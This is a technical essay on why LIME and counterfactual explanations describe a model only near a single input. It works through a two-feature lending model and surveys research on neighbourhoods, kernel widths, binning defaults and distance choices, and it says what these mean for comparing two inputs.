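# Why LIME and counterfactual explanations describe only a neighbourhood, and what that means for comparing two inputs

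## Explaining one prediction and comparing two

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that show people how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Much of the work deals with black-box models. A black-box model is a function f that one can query by submitting an input and reading the output, but whose inner workings are not used in the explanation. The owner may keep them secret, or they may be open to inspection but too complicated for even the model's builders to follow. An input is a list of values, one for each feature. For example, a lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job. The input space is the set of all possible inputs, with a measure of distance between them, so that two applicants can be near each other or far apart.

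Two of the best-known ways of explaining such a model are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and counterfactual explanations. LIME fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs around one input. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that receives a different decision. Both describe the model near a single input, but readers often have questions about several inputs. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what made the difference between them and someone with a similar file who got the loan. An auditor with ten thousand decisions on file may want to know which traits go with approval. The software produces explanations of single decisions. Whether those can also answer these questions depends on how the model behaves elsewhere in the input space, which they don't describe.

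### A small model with two features

Take a lender's model with two features, u and v, and the formula

f(u, v) = 4u − u² + uv.

Both features are in standardised units, so a one-unit step in u covers the same distance as a one-unit step in v. The lender approves every applicant whose output is at least 3.5. Applicant a, at (1, 0), has an output of 3 and fails, while applicant b, at (4, 1), has an output of 4 and passes. The straight-line distance between them is √10, or about 3.16. Both come from a population in which u and v are independent and uniformly distributed, u from −1 to 5 and v from −1 to 2. The lender approves about 37 percent of that population.

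The outputs at whole-number values of u and v are:

| | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 2 | u = 3 | u = 4 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 2 | −7 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| v = 1 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| v = 0 | −5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| v = −1 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −10 |

Along any row, the output rises to a peak and then falls, so more u helps an applicant up to a point and hurts beyond it. The peak is at u = 2 + v/2, which ranges from u = 1.5 for the lowest v in the population to u = 3 for the highest. One more unit of v adds exactly u to the output, which is a large increase for an applicant with u = 4, no change for one with u = 0, and a decrease for one with u below zero.

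Applicant a is on the rising side of this hill and b is on the falling side, so a little more u would raise a's output and lower b's. But b has both the larger u and the larger output, so someone who saw only the two files and the two decisions might well conclude that more u is always better.

### The region and the simple function inside it

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation of f at an input x as a pair (R, g), a definition that covers many of the methods in use. R, usually called the neighbourhood, is a region of the input space that contains x. The function g, usually called the surrogate, is a simple function on R that should imitate f there, and its fidelity is how closely it does so. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, they measure the loss of fidelity as the share of the population inside R on which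 g and f disagree. For a model with a numerical output, such as the lender's, they suggest a loss based on the mean squared difference between g and f.

Methods differ in their choice of R and g. Anchors looks for conditions under which the decision stays mostly the same. It uses a box of feature ranges as R and a constant as g, so g assigns everyone in the box the decision that x got. Gradient-based explanations use the rates at which the output changes as each feature moves, which imply a small ball around x and a linear g. LIME also uses a linear g, but it first recodes nearby points by their similarity to x, and it weights those points by distance instead of using a region with an edge, as the definition does. Both the gradient methods and LIME typically give the user a list of coefficients, with no statement of how far from x they hold.

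That omission matters because the usefulness of an explanation depends largely on the choice of R. If R is only the point a, the constant function g = 3 matches f perfectly but tells the applicant nothing beyond the output they already knew. If R is the whole input space, g has to approximate f everywhere, and then, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out, one could simply use g. They do not claim to know the best size in between. They treat size as a property of an explanation and measure it by local mass, the share of the population that falls inside R. In the lender's population, the balls of radius 1 around a and b each have a local mass of about 17 percent, and they do not touch. We therefore cannot infer anything about f at b from how well g matches f in the ball around a. Small regions also make an explanation hard to check from outside, which is the main result of their paper.

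*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026), which fits logical rules to neural networks trained on people's taste in recipes, uses one definition for both local and global explanations. A model from a set of candidates explains f on a region if its complexity stays below a set limit and its error there is within a small tolerance of the lowest error any candidate achieves. The explanation is local when the region is a ball around one input, and global when the region is the whole part of the input space that matters for the task.

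Fossemò and colleagues clearly intend the fidelity to be high, but under their wording a surrogate only has to be more faithful than the other candidates, so it can qualify even if its fidelity is low. Suppose the candidates are linear functions and the region is the lender's entire population. One of these functions has the lowest error, but it still cannot rise and then fall as u grows. Anyone reading a surrogate's coefficients also needs to know its fidelity and the inputs on which that fidelity was measured.

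### Three questions about one model

The lender's model can prompt at least three questions.

- The local question: how does f behave near a?
- The pairwise question: why do the two actual inputs a and b get different outputs?
- The population question: across many applicants, which differences in features go with which differences in output?

We can distinguish the three questions by asking what would make an answer to each one false. Suppose the lender rewrote f everywhere except in a ball around a. A correct answer to the local question would stay correct, because it concerns only the inside of the ball. An answer to the pairwise question would probably fail, because it has to explain the one-point gap between 3 and 4 in terms of three more units of u and one more of v. The answer to the population question averages over everyone, so dropping a and b from the data would make no noticeable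 difference.

Research on how people explain things to each other supports separating the local question from the pairwise one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's survey of over 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, found that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even if they leave Q unspoken. Miller's *Contrastive explanation* (2021) divides such questions into two types. A counterfactual question asks why P occurred rather than a hypothetical Q, called the foil, such as why the lender rejected a rather than approving it. A bi-factual question asks why P occurred in one situation but Q occurred in another, such as why the lender rejected a but approved b. Following the philosopher Ylikoski, Miller calls this actual Q the surrogate, a term unrelated to surrogate models such as g.

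In Miller's formal version, a situation is a model together with its input. A counterfactual question involves one situation, while a bi-factual question involves two. If both situations contain the same model, the question compares two inputs, as it does for a and b. The model may also differ while the input stays the same, as when someone asks why a retrained model gives a new output for an unchanged file. The two outputs can also be the same, so an applicant can ask why two very different files got the same result.

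Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller says a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" should name a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to not-Q. He illustrates this with a toy classifier of arthropods, in which a bee has six legs, a stinger, five eyes and four wings, and a fly has six legs, no stinger, five eyes and two wings. Having six legs is a cause of the output "bee", since the classifier would not return it for any other number. But a fly also has six legs, so an explanation of why the output was "bee" rather than "fly" should cite the stinger and the four wings instead.

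Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q" just means "why P and not Q", so an ordinary explanation of each half would do. Lipton answered that one can settle a contrastive question without knowing all the causes. In Miller's example, somebody who knows only that an insect has four wings can explain why it is a bee and not a fly, but couldn't give the full causes of either output. This dispute bears on the common habit of setting an explanation of a's output beside an explanation of b's. Both explanations may be accurate and still not identify what accounts for the difference between the outputs.

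In the arthropod example, the counterfactual and bi-factual questions have the same answer because the classifier's table has only one way to be a fly. But there are many ways to get the lender's approval, and someone answering the counterfactual question about a will usually choose one close to a. Someone answering the bi-factual question has to compare a with b, which may be far away and on the other side of the hill.

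People do ask for comparisons between two cases. Miller cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which some intensive care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what lay users want from explanations, participants who discussed a program for identifying birds expected it to point out the features that distinguish two similar birds, and one wanted to see the differences side by side. These interview remarks show that some people want such comparisons, but they don't establish how common this is. Miller wrote in 2021 that he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions.

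Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, have since treated the question in formal logic. For two instances with different properties, they look for three statements that are together as short as possible: one that holds only of the first instance, one that holds only of the second, and a context that both share. The context and the first statement together must guarantee the first outcome, and the context and the second statement must guarantee the second. If the question is why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" can appear only in the shared context, where it may separate both animals from crows. They treat the question about a single instance as a separate problem, and add a global problem that contrasts everything that has property P with everything that has property Q. They also observe that the contrastive explanations in earlier work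 were by nature local to the actual case.

Their approach needs the classifier as a logical formula, which is not available for a black box. They also prove that the two-instance problem is among the hardest in a complexity class that most computer scientists believe lies above NP.

### Which method answers which question

Designers of explanation software have guides that match methods to users' questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020) pairs local feature importance, which LIME produces, with the question "Why?". It pairs counterfactual examples with "Why?", "Why not?" and "How to be that?", the last of which asks what change would get the instance a different prediction. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) also lists counterfactuals under "Why not?". These pairings are sensible, but "Why?" alone doesn't show whether the person asking has a second applicant in mind. Sorting methods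 by the inputs they take makes this distinction clear.

| Method | What it takes in | Question it answers by design |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | f, one input and a neighbourhood | Local |
| Counterfactual explanation | f, one input and a different decision | Local, with a hypothetical contrast |
| Attribution with b as the baseline | f and both inputs | Pairwise |
| Regression of outputs on features | f and a whole population | Population |

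The counterfactual explanation is the entry most likely to be mistaken for a comparison of two given inputs, because it contains two points, the original input and an altered one. But the method selects the altered input, usually one close to the original, whereas a person who asks about a second input b has already chosen it.

An attribution gives each feature a number, its share of an output or of a difference between outputs, computed against a reference called the baseline. Many attribution methods are based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that these methods fall outside their (R, g) definition, since it is unclear what region or local function would correspond to them. The baseline determines what such a method compares. If the baseline is b, the method divides the difference between a's output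 and b's among the features. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the method compares a's output with the average output over that distribution, and b affects the result only through its weight in that average.

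## How LIME works and what its coefficients describe

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME gives the doctor a short list of the patient's symptoms with a weight on each. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the lack of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu before she accepts the prediction.

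LIME can explain any model that returns a number. For a classifier, the number is usually the probability of a class, and LIME explains each class separately. For the lender, LIME would explain the output f without using the approval threshold of 3.5.

### The algorithm

To explain f at an input x, LIME goes through five steps.

1. It rewrites x as a list x′ of ones and zeros that a person can read. In a text, each entry stands for a word that is present or absent. In an image, each entry stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, called a superpixel. The model itself may use quite different features.
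2. It makes altered versions of x′ by keeping a random selection of the ones and setting the rest to zero. The number it keeps is also random.
3. It turns each altered list z′ back into a full input z, such as the text with some words missing or the image with some patches greyed out, and queries f for the output.
4. It gives each sample a weight, which falls with the distance between z and x.
5. It fits a linear function g of the simplified features to the recorded outputs, with at most K non-zero coefficients.

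In symbols, LIME looks for the simple function g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the samples. The weights come from the exponential kernel π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample's weight falls with its distance from x but never reaches zero. A sample at distance σ has 37 percent of the weight of a sample at x, and a sample at distance 2σ has about 2 percent.

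Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the paper it is zero for up to K nonzero coefficients and infinite beyond that. An exact search for the best K features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares. A feature missing from the final list may still affect the output.

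"Why Should I Trust You?" says that a useful explanation has to match the model near x, but that local fidelity doesn't imply global fidelity. Features that matter across the whole model may not matter near x, and vice versa. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful near x, but the paper considers it an unsolved problem to find one for complex models that people can still read. It also describes two ways in which even the local explanation can fail. The simplified features may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, when a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. The other possibility is that f is so nonlinear near x that no linear function fits it there. For this second problem, the paper suggests estimating the fidelity on the samples and showing it to the user. The Python library returns such an estimate,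 the R² of the fit, which is the share of the variation in f's outputs across the weighted samples that g reproduces.

One of their experiments shows how a local explanation can lead to a finding about a whole dataset. They explained the predictions of a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data confirmed the suspicion: "Posting" appears in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those belong to the atheism class. LIME supplied the lead, but it took a count over the training set to establish the general claim. (They also propose a way of choosing a representative set of explanations, which belongs to the population question.)

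### Slopes at a and at b

With numerical features like the lender's, we can skip the ones and zeros and fit g to u and v directly. Suppose LIME samples around the input from a Gaussian distribution, and that the samples, after weighting, have a standard deviation of s in both directions. For a sample that differs from a by h in u and by k in v, the output is

3 + 2h + k − h² + hk.

For a sample that differs from b by the same amounts, it is

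4 − 3h + 4k − h² + hk.

The curved part, −h² + hk, is the same in both. Because the samples lie symmetrically around the input, h² and hk are uncorrelated with h and k, so the curved part doesn't tilt the fitted plane. It only lowers the plane by s², because its average is −s². The fit therefore gives slopes of (2, 1) at a and (−3, 4) at b for any width, which are also the local slopes of f at those points.

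The width does affect how well the plane fits:

| s | g at a (f = 3) | R² at a | g at b (f = 4) | R² at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.87 | 3.75 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.68 |

At s = 2, the surrogate predicts −1 for a, but the model's output is 3. The surrogate's coefficients are still the same as at s = 0.5, so a user who sees only the coefficients can't tell the two explanations apart.

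Each pair of slopes is correct near its own input, but the calculation for a did not use b. Predicting anything about b from a's slopes is therefore extrapolation, and may not be accurate.

To get these slopes from the Python library, the user has to turn off the binning of numerical features, which the next part describes, and centre the sampling distribution on the input. According to LIME's documentation, the library by default centres the Gaussian on the mean of the training data. The kernel then gives more weight to samples near the input, but this moves the centre of the weighted samples only part of the way towards it.

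The mean of the lender's population is (2, 0.5). With two features and the default width, the weighted samples are centred 47 percent of the way from that mean to the input. For applicant a, the centre is (1.53, 0.26) and the fitted slopes are (1.21, 1.53). For applicant b, the centre is (2.94, 0.74) and the slopes are (−1.15, 2.94). As the kernel widens, both applicants' slopes approach those at the population mean, (0.5, 2). These figures are in the lender's units, but the library divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training data before it fits g, so its printed coefficients need converting.

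### What the tabular software does by default

Most users of the tabular version never see slopes, because the library sorts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each sample, the tabular module, *lime tabular*, draws a bin for every feature, with probabilities equal to the bins' frequencies in the training data. It draws each feature separately, so it can combine values that no real person would have together, such as an age of twenty and thirty years in the current job. Each simplified feature is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the input and 0 otherwise. Finally, the module picks a value inside each bin and queries f.

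The coefficient of a binned feature is therefore about membership in the explained input's own bin. It compares the average output when the feature is in that bin with the average output when it is in one of the other three. In the lender's population the quartiles of u are 0.5, 2 and 3.5, and those of v are −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. If the values within each bin are spread evenly, then with an unlimited number of samples the default settings give:

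| Applicant | Condition on u | Coefficient | Condition on v | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 < u ≤ 2 | 2.55 | −0.25 < v ≤ 0.5 | −0.95 |
| b | u > 3.5 | −1.36 | 0.5 < v ≤ 1.25 | 1.14 |

The coefficient of v for a is correctly negative, even though more v would raise a's output. The mean of v is 0.125 in a's bin and 0.625 across the other three bins, so applicants in a's bin get lower outputs on average than applicants elsewhere. A loan officer who took the coefficients to mean that v counted against a and in favour of b would have misunderstood both.

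The two rows are also in different units. The figure of 2.55 compares the second quarter of the population with the other three quarters, while −1.36 compares the top quarter with the rest, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of any change in u.

If two inputs fall into the same bins, their coefficients have the same units, but under LIME's default settings the coefficients are also the same, apart from random variation in the samples. The lender rejects an applicant at (0.6, 0), whose output is 2.04, and approves one at (1.9, 0), whose output is 3.99. Both fall into a's bins, so LIME gives them the same explanation, which can't account for the different decisions.

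The default kernel does little to make these explanations local. For a table with p columns, the default width is 0.75√p. The code measures distance between the lists of ones and zeros, so the distance depends only on how many bins the sample and the input share. A sample that shares no bins with the input is at distance √p. The code takes the square root of the paper's exponential, which makes the kernel wider, so even this sample has 41 percent of the input's weight, regardless of the number of columns. A typical sample, which shares a quarter of its bins with the input, has 51 percent. The fit therefore draws on samples from the entire range of the training data, and the explanation depends on x mainly through the coding of the bins.

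*LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter on these settings, misstates the default for the R version of the software. It gives √p, but the code uses 0.75√p.

### What the theory establishes

Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg have derived what tabular LIME converges to. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first of their two papers, analyses a simplified version of the method applied to a linear model. In that setting, the average coefficients are proportional to the partial derivatives of f at x, so LIME picks out the features that matter. But they also prove that a user can make an important feature disappear from the explanation by changing a parameter, and that the surrogate's error in general stays above some positive amount.

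The kernel width can have this effect if the weights depend on distances between the actual feature values. Suppose f(x) = x, the single feature follows a standard normal distribution, and the input to explain is 0.5. Its quartile bin runs from 0 to about 0.67. With a very wide kernel, the average of x is 0.32 inside the bin and −0.11 outside it, so the coefficient is 0.43. With a very narrow kernel, almost all the weight outside the bin is just above 0.67, because that edge is closer to 0.5 than the edge at 0. The average outside the bin is then higher than the average inside, and the coefficient is about −0.17. At some width in between, the coefficient is exactly zero, even though f depends only on this feature.

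Their second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default implementation, which measures distance by counting bins. Here the width can't cancel a linear model's coefficient. LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's own coefficient multiplied by the feature's mean in the input's bin minus its mean in the other bins, and neither mean depends on the width. But the number of bins matters a great deal. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a case in which going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

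The lender's feature v shows why. With five equal bins, the middle one runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and has a mean of 0.5. The other four together also have a mean of 0.5, so an applicant in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero for v. This is a correct comparison of bin averages, but a reader would probably take it to mean that v has no influence.

The lender's model is not linear, so the kernel width has a small effect on the coefficients. The coefficient of u for a falls from 2.88 with an extremely narrow kernel to 2.50 with an extremely wide one. Even with the narrowest kernel, the coefficient reflects a comparison with all three other bins, including the one that starts at u = 3.5. A user who wants a more local explanation from the default software has to change the bins or turn them off.

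### Words and image patches

For text and images, LIME's simplified features are specific to one input. According to the documentation, text explanations use only words that occur in the document, and LIME perturbs the document by deleting every occurrence of a word. If one customer complaint contains "refund" and another doesn't, the second explanation has no coefficient for "refund" to compare with the first. If both contain it, each coefficient describes the effect of deleting it from that particular text. For a model that rates film reviews, deleting "good" from "a good film" should lower the rating, while deleting it from "not a good film" may well raise it.

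*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for LIME's coefficients when the number of samples is large. It shows that the coefficients are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The paper finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and small decision trees, and leaves more complex models to future work.

For images, LIME first cuts each picture into patches, and patch 12 of one photograph has no counterpart in another. An analyst could compare two explanations by eye and notice, for instance, that both highlight an animal's ears, but that comparison is the analyst's judgement and does not come from the coefficients.

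*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, the coefficient of a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Integrated gradients adds up the local slopes of f along a straight line from a reference image to the actual one. So the coefficient reflects f beyond the immediate vicinity of the input, including at images with much of the content missing. In that sense, image LIME already compares two inputs, but the second is a blanked-out copy of the first rather than another image the user has picked.

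The default kernel widths are 25 for text and 0.25 for images. Interpreting either number requires knowing the scale on which the software measures distance.

### A slope that changes sign with the width

The lender's slopes did not depend on the width, but only because f is quadratic. A function with one feature and a wave in it behaves differently:

f(x) = 0.5x − sin(2x).

Over a wide range of x, this function looks like a line with a slope of 0.5, but close to x = 0 its slope is −1.5.

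For Gaussian samples, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average of f's derivative over the samples. The derivative here is 0.5 − 2cos(2x). The average of cos(2x) over a Gaussian with centre 0 and standard deviation s is exp(−2s²), so the slope at x = 0 is 0.5 − 2exp(−2s²).

| s | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
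| 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The slope changes sign near s = 0.83, where the best line is flat and explains none of the variation in the output. The first and last rows both have high fidelity but show opposite effects of increasing x on the output, and each is correct for its own region.

The user may not have chosen s. With binning turned off and one feature, the library's default kernel width is 0.75 standard deviations of the training data. Combined with the spread of the samples, this makes s equal to 0.6 standard deviations. If the training data have a mean of 0, the slope at x = 0 is −0.47 when their standard deviation is 1 and +0.39 when it is 2. Two analysts could run the same software on the same model and input and report opposite effects only because they loaded different training sets.

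### Measured effects of the neighbourhood

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured how locality affects explanations of real models. They trained neural networks on 16 public datasets, after converting every attribute to yes/no features and splitting numerical attributes into quartile bins. They then explained ten inputs from each dataset, using at most five non-zero coefficients per explanation. They compared LIME with two methods of their own, which must reproduce f(x) exactly at the explained input.

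Their neighbourhood also has a parameter called σ, but unlike in LIME, a larger σ makes the neighbourhood more local. At σ = 0, each yes/no feature of a sample has an even chance of differing from the input's, and at σ = 1.75, about one feature in seven differs. To score an explanation, they take the samples for which the surrogate gives the same value as it does for x, and measure how far f's outputs for those samples are from f(x). They call this the relevance error.

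Koriche and colleagues varied σ from 0 to 1.75 on four of the datasets. As the neighbourhood shrank, the error fell by a factor of about three on Adult, an income dataset, and by about 1.7 on the two regression tasks, California Housing and Student Performance. On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, the error did not fall steadily. They note that their network for COMPAS had by far the largest prediction error of the 16, and suggest that it has little local structure for any explainer to find. This is a conjecture, since a model can predict badly and still be smooth.

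Some of the improvement on the other three datasets is expected from the measure, because inputs in a smaller neighbourhood are more like x and their outputs are more likely to be close to f(x) under any explanation. The experiment still indicates the size of the effect. Explaining the Adult model over the whole input space gives about three times the error of explaining it close to the input.

LIME's relevance error was between 1.2 and 1.6 times that of the two new methods at every value of σ. This is unsurprising, because those methods were designed to reduce that error. LIME's failure to reproduce f(x) matters more to its users. At σ = 1, its surrogate differed from f(x) in all 160 cases, and the average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on one called Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap was larger than 1. The two classes are labelled −1 and +1,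 so a gap of that size is enough to put the surrogate on the wrong side of zero for the input it is explaining. The lender's surrogate has the same defect at s = 2, where it gives −1 instead of 3.

Long texts raise a different difficulty because they contain so many words to perturb. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explained the answers of the large language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 to yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. Their example contract has 6,000 words. Standard LIME would need a coefficient for each word, but they allowed it only 1,000 samples. They tested the explanations by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer dropped. With LIME's explanations, the drop was zero for both models and both kinds of document.

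Focus-LIME narrows the neighbourhood before running LIME. A smaller, cheaper language model ranks the paragraphs, then the sentences within the best paragraphs, to select the passages to perturb. Liu and colleagues then run LIME on the large model, perturbing only the words in those passages and leaving the rest of the document unchanged. For GPT-4o, the average drop in probability rose from 0 to 0.48 on contracts and 0.29 on scientific papers. The gain must come from the narrowing, because a version that narrowed the neighbourhood without the smaller model did about equally well, while explaining the smaller model over the whole document, with ten times as many samples, again scored zero.

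Liu and colleagues also tried narrowing on film reviews averaging 228 words. The best neighbourhood improved the score by 11.4 percent on average, and by 32.2 percent when they deleted only the ten highest-ranked words. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because they selected the best neighbourhood after trying a series of them. The drawback of narrowing is that the coefficients describe changes to only a few sentences with the rest of the document held fixed, so they have even less in common with the explanation of a second document.

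LIME isn't the only explanation method that depends on a neighbourhood. In *The Dynamics of Explainability*, Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) applied SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, to a model that predicts heart disease. They changed the patients that SHAP uses for comparison, for example to patients with the opposite classification. The resulting feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.67 to 0.69 with the standard ranking, where 1 means the same order.

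### Repeated runs and nearly identical inputs

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same input give slightly different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" and credit the weighting for this. Their description fits the lender's model. With s = 1 and 5,000 samples, the library's default, a's slope for u would scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 100 samples, the standard deviation would be 0.36. But models with thousands of features need far more samples, and the user may not be able to afford them if each one is a query to a large language model.

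More samples do not help when the explanation jumps between neighbouring inputs. Koriche and colleagues cite 2018 work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which found that inputs with practically the same meaning can get very different linear explanations. The default bins alone produce such jumps. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* notes that a coefficient's sign can flip when the input crosses a bin boundary.

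Two of the lender's applicants, at (1, 0.49) and (1, 0.51), differ by only 0.02 in v, and f gives them nearly identical outputs of 3.49 and 3.51. The lender rejects the first and approves the second. The boundary between the second and third bins of v lies midway between them, at 0.5. With the default settings, the coefficient of v is −0.95 for the first applicant and +0.95 for the second. Anyone comparing the two explanations would wrongly conclude that v had counted strongly against the first applicant and strongly in favour of the second.

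Researchers have proposed several remedies. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) cites earlier work that includes S-LIME ("stabilized LIME"), OptiLIME and a set of statistical indices for LIME's stability. Liu and colleagues count GLIME among the methods that improve the sampling, but object that these methods still explain the model over a large neighbourhood.

Better sampling also doesn't determine which width to use. Choosing the width with the highest R² would favour the smallest width available, because a smooth function is almost straight over a short enough interval. Checking that the coefficients stay the same from run to run isn't enough to settle the choice either. With unlimited samples, every width in the table for 0.5x − sin(2x) gives perfectly stable coefficients, but the slope ranges from −1.46 to 0.50 across those widths.

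## How counterfactual explanations work and what a nearest change shows

A counterfactual explanation reports the model's actual decision for an altered input, which anyone with access to the model can check with one query. It therefore avoids one weakness of LIME, whose surrogate can be wrong even about the input it explains. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this to contest the decision or plan another application without understanding the model.

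The lender's statement covers only two incomes. Most readers will assume that £50,000 would also have been enough, but that is a guess about the model's decision at a third income.

### The search for an altered input

To find a counterfactual for an input x, Wachter and colleagues choose a target output y′ and look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second is the distance between the altered input and the original. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second, and the search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

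For applicant a, with a target of 3.5 and distance measured by adding up the changes in u and v, the best altered input leaves v alone and raises u:

| λ | Change in u | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.000 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 3.217 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.466 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 3.496 |

With a small λ, missing the target adds less to the objective than changing the input does. As λ grows, the solution approaches the decision boundary at a change of 0.293 but stays just on the rejected side, so the software has to take one more small step to produce a valid counterfactual.

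### The counterfactuals of a and b

Since we know the lender's formula, we can calculate the smallest changes exactly. For applicant a, at (1, 0), we look for a change that would get them approved. Applicant b, at (4, 1), is already approved, so a counterfactual for b shows what would have lost them the loan.

| Change allowed | From a to approval | From b to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| u only | up 0.29 | up 0.16 |
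| v only | up 0.50 | down 0.125 |
| Both, by straight-line distance | 0.23, to (1.19, 0.13) | 0.10, to (4.06, 0.92) |

If each applicant receives the smallest change to a single feature, the explanation changes u for applicant a and v for applicant b. Raising u would get applicant a the loan but make applicant b lose theirs. Both explanations are correct because a and b are on opposite sides of the hill.

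Even for a, the advice to raise u fails if u goes too high. With v at 0, the lender approves applicants whose u is between 1.29 and 2.71 and rejects those with a higher u. Someone who started at a and raised u to 3 would still be rejected, with the same output of 3 as before.

### How the distance decides the answer

Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median. A change therefore adds less to the total if the feature varies widely across the population. Adding up absolute rather than squared changes favours sparse solutions, which alter few features and are easier to communicate.

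Both effects show up in the lender's model. Near a, a unit of u raises the output by more than a unit of v does. If distance counts every unit of change equally, the nearest counterfactual changes only u. Straight-line distance squares the changes, which penalizes one large change more than two small ones, so the nearest counterfactual changes both features.

The median absolute deviation is 1.5 for u and 0.75 for v, so under the suggested weighting, a change of one unit in u counts half as much as a change of one unit in v. The explanation for a stays the same, but the explanation for b switches from lowering v by 0.125 to raising u by 0.16, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed.

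Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would give each student an average predicted score. For one student, whose prediction was below average, the answers were:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
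| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, divided by the median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

With the first distance, the search returned an impossible grade average, because grades have a much smaller range than exam scores and changing them adds little to the distance. Without further constraints, it also returned race codes such as −0.4, although the only codes in the dataset are 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues then restricted race to those two values. In another experiment, on diabetes risk, they kept every feature within the range seen in the training data.

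These constraints are simple ways to make a counterfactual plausible. Other methods add a term that rewards closeness to the training data. Plausibility is hardest to achieve for images, where much the same search produces adversarial perturbations, which people can barely see but which change the classifier's label. For tabular data, a search that changes each feature independently can also produce implausible changes, such as getting a higher degree and becoming younger.

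In the law school example, the valid counterfactuals for the Black students changed race to white, which is evidence that the model's output depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to their predictions. Applicant a's explanation likewise leaves out v, although a half-unit change in v would also get them the loan.

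### Sets of counterfactuals

Applicants who can't make the suggested change need an alternative. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore proposed DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals together. It minimises

average loss + λ₁ · average distance from x − λ₂ · diversity.

The loss is zero once an output is past the decision threshold by a set margin. A squared loss would still penalise the output's distance from the target after the decision had changed, so the counterfactual would include a larger change than the person needs.

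Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between counterfactuals. The similarity of two counterfactuals is 1/(1 + distance between them). For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1 and a diversity of zero. The lender's two single-feature options for a, at (1.29, 0) and (1, 0.5), are 0.79 apart if we add the differences in each feature, which gives a similarity of 0.56 and a diversity of 0.69.

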